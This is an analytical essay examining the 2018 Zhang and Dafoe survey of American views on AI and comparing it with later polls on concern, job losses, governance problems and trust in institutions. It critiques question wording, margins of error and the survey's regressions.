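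Inattention can explain some of the missing answers but not the differences between terms, because the survey assigned terms at random. Of those who saw "automation", 52% chose Google Search, 16 percentage points more than in the AI group. The gap for Google Translate was also 16 points. Many people evidently knew that these services ran automatically but didn't think of them as AI.

The authors offer two explanations besides inattention. One is that many people had heard little about the technology. In 2017, for example, only 9% of the British public had heard of the term "machine learning". The other is the AI effect, the tendency to stop thinking of something as AI once it becomes commonplace. A poll cited in the 2019 report found that 85% of Americans were already using products with AI, such as navigation apps and streaming services. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

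When people rated AI as a global risk, they were given no definition, and many probably had robots, driverless cars and drones in mind. The question about support for developing AI partly corrected this by listing examples. These included translation, predicted Google searches, film recommendations and identifying people from photos, which closely match the four products that most people had failed to recognize as AI. About 87% of respondents would have seen at least one of these four examples, so the support they expressed was for a broader and more ordinary technology than many had probably imagined a few minutes earlier.

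It is unclear how long that correction lasted. When respondents later rated their confidence in Google and Facebook as developers of AI, some may still not have thought of those companies' main products as AI. The experiment also suggests that "AI" and "robots" got nearly the same answers on careful management partly because many people in 2018 saw robots as the most obvious example of AI.

That is much less likely now. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that awareness of AI has risen because many people are knowingly using it for the first time. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 79% had used or interacted with AI in the past month. If a pollster repeated the 2018 questions word for word today, respondents would have something different in mind, probably a chatbot.

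### Later polls on AI in general

The longest of these later series comes from Pew. Since late 2022 it has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results, along with those for a slightly different question from 2021:

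| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

The 2021 version began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". This seems to have mattered little, since the new wording produced almost the same answers a year later. Concern rose from 38% to 52% in 2023 while the wording stayed the same, so the change is almost certainly real. It came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, and concern has barely moved since.

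Pew's figures look like a complete reversal of the answers to the 2018 support question, partly because the questions were worded differently. A person can feel more worried than excited about a technology and still want it developed. Even within the 2018 survey, slightly more respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence than opposed it (31% to 27%), although more expected it to be bad for humanity than good (34% to 27%).

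In the Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared recent polls by five organizations to see how much wording matters. The article included only polls with random samples, a rule that would have excluded the 2018 survey. More people were negative than positive in every poll, but the size of the gap varied. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. In Pew's and Gallup's polls, which offered a middle answer, only 9% were positive.

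The polls can be compared roughly by leaving out everyone who chose a middle answer or none. Of the remaining respondents, 15% were positive in Pew's poll, 32% in Annenberg's and 38% in Quinnipiac's. So different questions in the same year can produce results more than 20 points apart. The 2018 figure of 65% is still far higher than any of these, which suggests that wording explains only part of the difference.

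A better comparison uses two polls that both asked about AI's effects over the next ten years. In the Northeastern and Gallup poll published in 2018, 77% expected positive effects and 23% negative ones. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 18% expected a positive effect on the United States, 39% a negative one, and 35% an equal mix. Annenberg's middle option lowers both the positive and negative figures, but it doesn't easily explain the shift from more than three to one positive to about two to one negative. Americans have probably become considerably more negative about AI since 2018, though the exact size of the change is unknown.

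The decline hasn't been steady on every measure. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, while Pew's figures were nearly flat over those two years. According to Semafor, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in one year. The apparent trend over one or two years therefore depends on the poll.

### Too fast?

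Pollsters now also ask about the speed of AI development, a question the 2018 survey didn't include. In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. The share who thought it too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

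In February 2026 Pew had asked a similar question but included a "not sure" option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. If opinion didn't change much between the two polls, most people who chose "not sure" would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slow", and hardly any would have said "too fast". This suggests that most people who say AI is moving too fast do think so. Pew often includes a "not sure" option, and Eileen Yam, who works on its surveys, told the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that around 20% of people choose it on some AI questions.

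However, a small change in the question can alter its meaning. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how the pace of AI compared with people's expectations, and 51% said it was moving faster than they had expected. This measures surprise, and people can be surprised and pleased. Calling the pace "too fast" is a criticism, but people who hold that view may still support developing AI, only more slowly, so it doesn't contradict the 41% from 2018.

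### Age and party since 2018

The age pattern has also changed. In 2018, adults under 38 were the most supportive age group after adjustment for other traits. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found for the first time that a majority of adults under 30, 55%, were more concerned than excited about AI. That made them as concerned as people in their 30s and 40s and people over 65. In Annenberg's summer survey, the under-30s were the most pessimistic age group, with 47% expecting a negative effect on the country and 11% a positive one.

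Republicans and Democrats have switched positions on AI. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in 2018, and in Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely to be mainly concerned. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reported that this gap had closed. By June 2026 it had reversed, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited, according to figures quoted by Roser. The difference was larger in a September 2026 poll by YouGov, which had also run the 2018 survey. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

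Question wording probably doesn't explain the switch, because Pew asked both parties the same question in 2023 and 2026. Hostility to the president's party may have contributed, since Republicans were more worried under Joe Biden and Democrats are more worried under Donald Trump. But Trump was also president in June 2018, when Democrats were more supportive than Republicans. AI was probably not yet a partisan issue for most people then.

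## Which AI problems Americans ranked as likely and important

A person's support for AI in general reveals little about which of its effects they fear, so Zhang and Dafoe asked about 13 specific problems, which they called governance challenges. Each respondent saw five of them and estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. Respondents also rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage each problem carefully, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

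### The 13 problems

The table gives the average answers, with the problems in order of US likelihood multiplied by importance.

| Problem | What the description covered | Likely in US | Likely worldwide | Importance (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | AI helps governments, companies and employers watch people | 69% | 71% | 2.56 |
| Data privacy | Companies train algorithms on personal data without protecting it | 67% | 69% | 2.62 |
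| Digital manipulation | Bots and other AI spread false or harmful content online | 69% | 71% | 2.53 |
| Cyber attacks | AI helps hackers steal data or shut down power grids | 66% | 69% | 2.59 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Self-driving cars and trucks endanger people | 62% | 61% | 2.56 |
| Technological unemployment | Automation takes people's jobs | 62% | 65% | 2.50 |
| Value alignment | AI systems unintentionally act against their users' values | 60% | 64% | 2.55 |
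| Disease diagnosis | AI makes wrong or unexplained diagnoses | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| US-China arms race | Both countries rush military AI into use | 60% | 63% | 2.52 |
| Hiring bias | AI discriminates against job applicants | 60% | 62% | 2.54 |
| Autonomous weapons | Military robots attack without human control | 55% | 62% | 2.58 |
| Criminal justice bias | AI discriminates in sentencing and parole | 56% | 58% | 2.53 |
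| Critical AI systems failure | Accidents in military systems or infrastructure kill 10% or more of humanity | 55% | 58% | 2.47 |

Surveillance, data privacy, digital manipulation and cyber attacks ranked highest. On average, respondents thought these four were about seven percentage points more likely to affect Americans than the next six problems in the table. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were covering all four widely at the time, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had involved at least two of them. The ranking may therefore partly reflect the news of spring 2018.

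Respondents expected most of the problems to be slightly more common worldwide than in the United States. The largest gap, 7.6 points, was for autonomous weapons. Respondents may have pictured such weapons in foreign wars, but they weren't asked why they answered this way.

Most of the descriptions named a danger to prevent, but two named a policy: "Ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons" and "Guarantee a good standard of living for those who lose their jobs to automation". Someone who expected mass unemployment but disliked welfare programs could reasonably have called the second one unimportant. That may be why technological unemployment ranked fifth for likelihood in the United States but second to last for importance. The text on criminal justice also mistakenly referred to AI's potential to make less biased "hiring decisions".

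### Why likelihood decides the order

Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers by multiplying each problem's average likelihood by its average importance, which they describe as giving the two ratings equal weight. Surveillance, for example, scored 0.69 × 2.56 = 1.77, and critical AI systems failure scored 0.55 × 2.47 = 1.36.

Likelihood affects the combined score far more than importance does, because the importance ratings hardly differ. The highest importance rating (2.62) is only 6% above the lowest (2.47), while the highest US likelihood rating is 26% above the lowest. Sorting the problems by likelihood alone moves none of them more than two places from their combined ranking. Sorting them by importance alone changes the order much more. Autonomous weapons rise from eleventh to third, and digital manipulation falls from third to a tie for eighth.

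The importance ratings are close together because respondents could rate every problem highly without having to choose between them. For each problem, between 53% and 64% of respondents chose "very important", the highest answer. With around 770 answers per problem, each average has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, a third of the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The data show that respondents considered privacy more important than critical system failures, but they can't reliably rank the problems in between. Asking respondents to choose their top three would have separated the problems better.

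### Value alignment and a failure that kills a tenth of humanity

People rated value alignment as more important to manage than critical AI systems failure, which is the hardest result to explain. The description of value alignment was abstract, and its one concrete example was that an AI system might end up "physically harming people". The description of critical AI systems failure mentioned accidents that could cause "10 percent or more of all humans to die", which would have been more than 700 million people in 2018.

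Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people discount improbable harms. Deaths on that scale would matter more if they happened, so respondents must have taken into account how unlikely they were. Zhang and Dafoe recommend reading all the importance ratings this way. But if they are right, their combined score counts probability twice, once in the likelihood rating and again in the importance rating.

The likelihood answers fit this explanation poorly. On average, respondents gave critical failures a 55% chance in the United States, compared with 60% for value alignment. Weighting by those figures would reduce the importance of critical failures by less than a tenth relative to value alignment, far too little to offset the difference between some injuries and hundreds of millions of deaths. Autonomous weapons are another counterexample, since respondents rated them the least likely of the 13 problems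 in the United States but the third most important. Across all 13 problems, the correlation between US likelihood and importance is only 0.42, and it falls to 0.26 without critical failures.

A different explanation is that many people didn't believe the 10% figure. The description presented it as something that "some worry" about, so a reader could easily dismiss it and still expect power cuts or hospital failures. The likelihood question made this easier because it asked whether the problem would affect "large numbers of people", not whether a tenth of humanity would die. Some answers do suggest disbelief. About 7% of respondents gave critical failures less than a 5% chance of affecting Americans, compared with 4% for value alignment, and 2.9% called the problem "not at all important", compared with 1.6%. These groups are too small to account for the whole difference.

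The wording may also have made value alignment seem more important. Its heading was "Make sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and few people would call safety unimportant. The heading for the other problem, "Prevent critical AI systems failures", sounds more technical, and the description mentioned deaths only in its last few words. Half of the respondents finished the whole survey within 13 minutes, so some probably didn't read that far.

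The gap in importance may also be due to chance. It is 0.08 points, a bit more than twice its standard error as calculated from the published answer counts, which would be statistically significant if this were the only pair compared. But 13 problems make 78 pairs, and about four of them would show a gap that large by chance even if people considered all the problems equally important. It is safer to conclude that mentioning mass death in a problem's description didn't make people rate it as more important.

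The existing data could narrow down the explanations, because about 256 respondents probably rated both problems. If Zhang and Dafoe's explanation is correct, the gap in importance should disappear among those who considered the two equally likely. If the gap remained, wording or inattention would be a better explanation.

### Age and computer science degrees

Importance ratings varied more by respondents' age than by problem. According to Zhang and Dafoe, 85% of respondents aged 73 and over considered each of the problems very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. That 45-point gap is about four times the 11-point gap between data privacy, which people most often rated very important (64%), and critical failures, which they rated so least often (53%).

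Careless answers can't explain most of the age gap. Bogus respondents often claim to be young, and random clicking would lower the share of young people choosing any one answer. But about half of the young respondents would have had to click at random to lower a true figure of 60% to 40%.

People with a degree in computer science or engineering rated the problems as less important than other people did. In the survey report's regression, the difference was 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 3, about as large as the difference between people aged 54 to 72 and those under 38. The model lets each trait have a different effect on each problem, so these estimates strictly apply only to the baseline problem, hiring bias. The claim that older people and people without such degrees worry more about AI problems in general depends on the subgroup percentages, which show the same pattern for nearly every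 problem.

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that these differences in concern could explain who supports developing AI, but the evidence on degree holders is against this. Having a degree was associated with lower concern but hardly any additional support once they accounted for other computing experience. That experience was associated with much higher support but no difference in concern (−0.01). If lower concern led to support, the degree should have been linked to more support than the experience was.

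The explanation also fits the age pattern poorly, because concern kept rising with age but support did not keep falling. People aged 38 to 53 supported AI about as little as those aged 73 and over, although their level of concern was much closer to that of young adults.

### AI among 15 global risks

All 13 problems involved AI, so the ratings can't show how much AI worried people compared with other dangers. The survey had opened with a separate task on 15 global risks that allowed this comparison. Zhang and Dafoe defined a global risk as an uncertain event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. They took the risks from a 2018 World Economic Forum report and simplified the descriptions. Respondents judged how likely each risk was to happen within ten years and how large its impact would be, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

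| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather | 65% | 2.73 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

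Respondents rated AI as the least likely of the 15 risks, tied with synthetic biology, and only the failure to address climate change got a lower average impact rating. They rated the seven risks left out of the table, such as food crises and terrorist attacks, higher than AI on both likelihood and impact.

AI's average impact rating was low mainly because more people expected little harm from it. Of those who rated AI, 22% expected only minimal or minor harm, compared with 9% for a global recession and 6% for a conflict between major countries. About 15% expected catastrophic harm from AI, the same share as for a recession or a conflict.

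Zhang and Dafoe contrast the public's low rating with experts who consider unsafe AI a serious danger, citing the World Economic Forum's report among their sources. But according to their footnote, the nearly 1,000 experts the Forum surveyed also rated the adverse consequences of new technologies as less likely and less harmful than most other risks. That category combined AI with synthetic biology and geoengineering, so the ratings don't measure views on AI alone, but they provide no evidence that these experts were more worried than the public. A low rank is also weak evidence that a danger is remote. Respondents considered only three risks less likely than the spread of infectious diseases, and the COVID-19 pandemic began less than two years later.

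Zhang and Dafoe warn against taking the probabilities literally, because the 15 average likelihoods together imply that about eight of these global disasters would happen within ten years. They suggest that people may think the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have understood "significant negative impact" as fairly mild. They doubt the second explanation, since respondents rated most of the impacts between moderate and severe. A third possibility is that unsure respondents stayed close to the middle option, 40–60%, which would pull every average toward 50%.

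The same warning applies to the 13 AI problems, which used the same answer options. On average, respondents gave critical AI systems failure, described as an AI accident that kills a tenth of humanity, a 58% chance of affecting large numbers of people worldwide. In the other task, they gave harmful consequences of AI, described as AI seriously harming a tenth of humanity, only 45%. The accident is one example of such harm, so it can't be more likely. Many respondents must have had a much milder failure in mind, or been swayed by the detail in the longer description. The averages are useful for comparing problems within one task, but not as forecasts.

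### Will automation create more jobs than it eliminates?

Zhang and Dafoe adapted their question about jobs from eight surveys that the US National Science Foundation ran between 1983 and 2003. Those surveys asked whether "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". Zhang and Dafoe replaced "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI" and tested four versions of the statement, one without a time frame and three with different time frames.

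| Time frame | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| 10 years | 21% | 53% | 26% |
| 20 years | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| 50 years | 22% | 54% | 24% |

The differences between the versions were small enough to be due to chance. This puzzled the authors, because anyone who expects machines to take over more and more work should be gloomier about 50 years than about ten. They suggest that people may expect disruption at first and then a recovery as institutions adapt. A simpler explanation is that each person saw only one version, so many may have answered from a general feeling about machines and jobs, whatever the number of years.

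Agreement was 12 points lower than in 2003, and the share who didn't know was 18 points higher. Disagreement must have fallen by about six points, so Americans had become less certain, not simply more pessimistic. If the comparison used the version without a time frame, agreement among people with an opinion fell from about 41% to 35%, half the 12-point drop among all respondents.

Zhang and Dafoe offer three possible reasons for the change. AI could affect more of the economy than factory automation, which may have made people less sure of the answer. The earlier surveys took place by telephone and this one online, and some studies have found that online surveys produce more "don't know" answers, though others have not. Opinion may also have changed. The online format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 10% of the same respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether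 they supported AI. The data can't separate the effect of the new wording from a change in opinion, since nobody received the old wording in 2018. Giving the old wording to a random quarter of the sample would have shown how much the new wording mattered.

### Later polls on jobs

Job losses feature more prominently in recent surveys than in the 2018 ranking. In their 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues call unemployment one of the most prominent risks people see in AI, though not yet an overwhelming concern. Newcomer's *Recent Polls Show Job Fears & Lack of Oversight Driving Negative Views* also names fear of job losses as a main reason Americans dislike AI. The difference from 2018 is probably due in part to the earlier survey's wording, which combined job losses with a guaranteed standard of living.

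McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, which made them as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses.

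The closest comparison from 2018 is the version of the jobs statement with a 20-year time frame. Among people who took a side, 29% in 2018 and 7% in 2026 expected more jobs to appear than disappear. Some of that difference comes from the question format. The 2018 survey asked people whether they agreed with an optimistic statement, and some people agree with almost any statement, while Pew offered a neutral choice between more jobs and fewer. The rise from 64% to 71% is better evidence of a change, because Pew asked the same question both times.

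Fear for one's own job has usually been less common than concern about automation in general. In a 1965 Louis Harris survey cited by Marist Poll, only 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work. The World Economic Forum's *How Americans see automation and the workplace in 7 charts* (2019) reports a Pew survey from December 2018, six months after Zhang and Dafoe's. In it, 82% of adults expected robots and computers to do much of today's human work by 2050, but only 37% of workers expected this for their own type of work. Dreksler and colleagues found the same pattern in later surveys, in which most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years.

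## Trust in institutions to build and manage AI

Most respondents thought it was important for tech companies and governments to manage the 13 AI problems carefully. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how much people trusted these and other institutions with AI. University researchers and the US military scored highest and Facebook lowest, but the scores come from two questions with different lists of institutions.

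### Two questions and two lists

Respondents answered two questions about their confidence in institutions, one on whether they would "develop AI in the best interests of the public" and the other on whether they would "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's interest. For each question, respondents rated five randomly chosen institutions on a four-point scale. The table gives the share with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence, and a dash means the institution was not on that question's list.

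| Institution | To develop AI | To manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tech companies | 44% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 44% | 38% |
| International research organizations (e.g., CERN) | 41% | 37% |
| Amazon | 40% | 35% |
| Google | 39% | 33% |
| Apple | 37% | 33% |
| Facebook | 19% | 21% |
| University researchers | 50% | – |
| US military | 49% | – |
| Non-profit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI) | 40% | – |
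| National Security Agency (NSA) | 38% | – |
| FBI | 35% | – |
| CIA | 35% | – |
| NATO | 30% | – |
| US civilian government | 30% | – |
| Partnership on AI | – | 39% |
| Non-government scientific organizations (e.g., AAAI) | – | 38% |
| United Nations | – | 29% |
| International organizations (e.g., UN, EU) | – | 28% |
| US federal government | – | 27% |
| US state governments | – | 27% |

Only the first seven of the 21 entries appear in both lists, though Zhang and Dafoe write in the 2020 paper that the lists "differed slightly" because some institutions seemed unsuited to one of the questions. Respondents rated universities and the military only as developers of AI, and the federal government, under that name, only as a manager of it.

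The summary of the 2019 report nevertheless gives a single ranking, with universities and the military first, then scientific organizations, tech companies and intelligence agencies, then governments and the UN, and finally Facebook. The main text makes a similar slip by citing OpenAI as an example of the organizations that Americans trust more than governments to manage AI, although respondents rated OpenAI's category only for developing AI.

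Some readers repeated the confusion between building and managing AI. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported no consensus on who should govern AI, but its supporting figures, 50% for universities and 49% for the military, measure trust in them to build it.

Mixing the questions may not have changed the order much. Across the seven entries on both lists, average confidence was 38% for developing AI and 34% for managing it. If confidence in universities and the military had dropped by the same three or four points, they would still have ranked highest for managing AI. But respondents were not asked about either in that role, and someone could trust the military to develop AI without wanting it to set rules for civilian uses such as hospital software.

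Two figures in the report's text also differ from its tables. The text gives 41% for tech companies and 26% for the federal government as managers of AI, but the tables add up to 41.8% and 27.1%. Dropping the decimals from each answer's percentage before adding produces the printed numbers, so this is probably a rounding mistake, and it doesn't affect any conclusion.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

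The gap between two institutions in the same list generally has to be about five points to exceed the margin of error. Universities and the military are therefore statistically tied in public trust to develop AI. Universities' 5.7-point lead over tech companies just exceeds the margin, but the military's 4.9-point lead over tech companies does not. Facebook is 11 points below the next lowest institution, far more than chance would explain.

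Tech companies led the federal government by 15 points in public trust to manage AI, about three times the margin of error. Facebook was clearly last, but the order among the five most trusted institutions (tech companies, the Partnership on AI, scientific organizations, Microsoft and CERN-like bodies) could be due to chance, as could the order among the UN, international organizations, the federal government and the states.

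Confidence in the military to develop AI was 20 points higher than confidence in the civilian government, with the intelligence agencies in between, so these results don't show that Americans trusted companies more than government in general. Zhang and Dafoe point out that the answers resemble people's general opinions of these institutions. In a 2016 Pew survey, large majorities had confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. Many respondents in 2018 probably applied a view they already held to a technology they knew little about.

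Zhang and Dafoe write that university researchers were the only developers in whom a majority had at least a fair amount of confidence. That majority is uncertain, because it was 50.15% with a margin of error of almost four points. They also count people who answered "don't know" as lacking confidence. Among those with an opinion, 59% trusted universities to develop AI and 56% trusted the military. Non-profits, CERN-like bodies and tech companies each had the trust of slightly more than half. No institution had the trust of half this group to manage AI, and the federal government had 31%.

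### Tech companies, unfamiliar names and Facebook

"Tech companies" as a group scored higher than every company named. Microsoft was only half a point behind the group for developing AI, but the five named companies averaged 36% for developing AI and 32% for managing it, eight to ten points below the group. Excluding Facebook raises these averages to 40% and 35%, which removes about half of the gap for developing AI and less than a third of the gap for managing it.

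The rest of the difference may come from what people pictured. A general phrase can bring to mind useful products, small firms or engineers, while a company's name also brings to mind its scandals and market power. The survey had no follow-up question about which companies people had in mind, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Either way, citing the 42% as trust in the large companies that were building AI overstates that trust.

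Between 18% and 23% of respondents answered "don't know" about NATO, the Partnership on AI, and organizations like OpenAI, AAAI and CERN, compared with 11% to 15% for the other institutions. AAAI is a scientific association for AI researchers, and the Partnership on AI brings together tech companies, academics and civil society groups. Zhang and Dafoe included CERN, a European physics laboratory, because some policy researchers had proposed a politically neutral AI research center modeled on it.

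Respondents could see a short explanation of OpenAI, AAAI, CERN and NATO by moving the mouse over each name. The survey gave no such explanation for tech companies or governments. The explanation for OpenAI included the phrase "seeks to develop safe AI", and the one for AAAI mentioned "responsible use". Respondents who knew nothing else about these organizations may have been rating the explanations.

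OpenAI's score is also dated because the organization's structure has changed. The survey listed it as "a non-profit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI)", which was accurate in June 2018, but in March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. The 40% measures confidence in a little-known non-profit, so it can't be used to infer how Americans would have rated the maker of ChatGPT.

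Facebook scored low in the survey, but distrust of the company predated the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In the authors' July 2017 pilot, participants already had substantially less confidence in Facebook than in other institutions to develop and regulate AI. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data leak on April 10 and 11, 2018, and Cambridge Analytica announced its closure on May 2, five weeks before the survey began. The scandal may have deepened the distrust, but the pilot can't be used to measure by how much, because its participants were not comparable to the later sample.

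### Does trust predict support for AI?

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe explain why trust affected attitudes toward genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Most people can't judge the risks of these technologies themselves, so they rely on scientists, companies and regulators. For example, people who distrusted the food industry and trusted environmental watchdogs tended to oppose modified food, and Americans with less confidence in nanotechnology business leaders saw the technology as riskier. The public also has to rely on experts with AI, so people who trust the institutions behind it should be more willing to support it.

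Zhang and Dafoe report that this was not so. They sorted the institutions into four types: US government, international, corporate and "others", such as universities and non-profits. For each question, they ran a regression with support for developing AI as the outcome, measured from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The data had 10,000 rows, one for each rating by the 2,000 respondents. The regressions controlled for demographic traits and compared the first three types with "others".

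| Type of institution | Coefficient, trust to develop (standard error) | Coefficient, trust to manage (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.02) |
| International | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| US government | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |

None of the six coefficients differs detectably from zero, in contrast to the studies of food and nanotechnology.

The regressions may not have tested this. The reported F-statistics have 79 degrees of freedom, which means that each model has 79 terms besides the intercept. Three terms for type of institution, 19 for demographic traits and the 57 products of the two add up to exactly 79, so none can be a separate trust score. The regression on the 13 AI problems has the same structure, and the terms in it that correspond to type of institution only identify the problems.

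If the three terms here are also only labels, the coefficients compare people who rated a company with people who rated a university. The survey software assigned the institutions at random, so the coefficients would be close to zero however strongly trust and support were related. The terms may instead be trust scores split by type of institution, and the published tables fit either reading. Even then, a coefficient of zero relative to "others" could mean that trust in companies matters as much as trust in universities, rather than that neither matters.

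Researchers could settle the question with the public data by averaging each person's confidence ratings and checking whether people with higher averages were more supportive of AI. Until then, the null result is weak evidence.

If it is genuine, several explanations are possible:

- **The object of support.** People buy and eat modified food from the industry they are asked to trust. The support question described AI through examples such as translation and spam filters, which a person can like without trusting Google or the Pentagon.
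- **The measure of trust.** The questions covered only whether an institution would act in the public's interest. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future surveys also measure competence, transparency and honesty. Each person also rated only five institutions per question, and such a rough measure weakens any correlation.
- **The grouping.** The US government type combined the military, the intelligence agencies and the civilian government. If people who trusted the military were less keen on AI and people who trusted the civilian government were keener, the two patterns would cancel out.

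In a 2025 study with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup describes public trust as closely tied to the adoption and use of AI. But using a product is different from supporting a technology, and people may also come to trust AI because they use it.

### What machine learning researchers thought

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put similar questions to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading conferences on machine learning. Of those they emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents had somewhat less citation impact than nonrespondents and were more likely to work at universities.

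The researchers answered one question on trust instead of two. They rated how much they would trust an organization that could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" to do so in the public's interest. The table compares the average scores on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

| Institution | Researchers, 2019 | Public, to develop, 2018 | Public, to manage, 2018 |
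|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organizations (e.g., AAAI) | 2.12 | – | 1.35 |
| CERN-like research organizations | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | – | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | – | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
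| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The paper also gives a combined public score for each institution that appears in both lists, but these scores contain an error. Facebook's combined score is 0.78, lower than both of the scores it is supposed to average, so the separate scores are safer to use.

Disagreement was largest over the military. Only 56 researchers based in the United States rated it, but the gap of 0.83 points is about four times its margin of error. The different wording could account for part of the gap, since a military "shaping" advanced AI suggests weapons more strongly than a military "developing" AI does. Many researchers also had in mind Project Maven, Google's image analysis work for the Department of Defense. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.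 In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

Their objections depended on how the AI would be used. Fifty-eight percent would strongly oppose colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Almost a third said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on such weapons.

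Researchers trusted the UN and scientific bodies much more than the public did. Some of this is trust in their own profession, because AAAI is an association of AI researchers. Researchers working in the United States trusted the US government about as much as the public did, rating it 1.11, compared with the public's 1.05 for the federal government as a manager of AI. Both groups rated Facebook lowest among the American companies.

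Researchers' trust also varied with their background. Those with undergraduate degrees from China gave Chinese tech companies an average trust rating of 1.29, compared with 0.46 among those with American degrees. Familiarity may also help explain the American public's trust in the US military.

The same survey asked researchers to rate the importance of the 13 AI problems. Their ratings were similar to the public's on most problems, but they rated competition between the United States and China much lower, at 1.77 out of 3 compared with the public's 2.52. The questions were not quite the same, since the public was asked about preventing an "arms race" and researchers about reducing risks from "competition". Unlike the public, researchers rated preventing critical AI system failures as more important than value alignment (2.57 and 2.35).

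Sixty-eight percent of the researchers thought that AI safety should have higher priority in their field. The figure was 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but that survey defined safety research differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it.

### The RAND study

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) made people choose between institutions, whereas Americans surveyed in 2018 had rated them one at a time. The three researchers work at RAND, an American research organization, and surveyed 2,000 adults through its American Life Panel in March and April 2025. They presented the study at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

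Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible entity to oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. They then picked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above".

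"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among respondents who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership, while private firms and the US government had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues infer that the public may see partnerships as more legitimate than control by one government or by companies alone.

How much this supports their inference depends on what "none of the above" meant. They treat it as having no opinion, since there was no "don't know" option, but it is also the natural answer for someone who distrusts everyone on the list. In 2018, when people could say either that they had no confidence in the federal government to manage AI or that they didn't know, 32% had no confidence and only 13% didn't know. If the proportions were similar in 2025, many of those who chose "none of the above" were expressing distrust.

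The study's regression gives some support to both readings. It estimates how each trait changes the odds of choosing an option over "none of the above". People who considered American leadership in AI important were more likely to choose every other option, which suggests that less engaged people picked "none". But people who cared more about monitoring also preferred "none" to private firms, which looks more like distrust than indifference.

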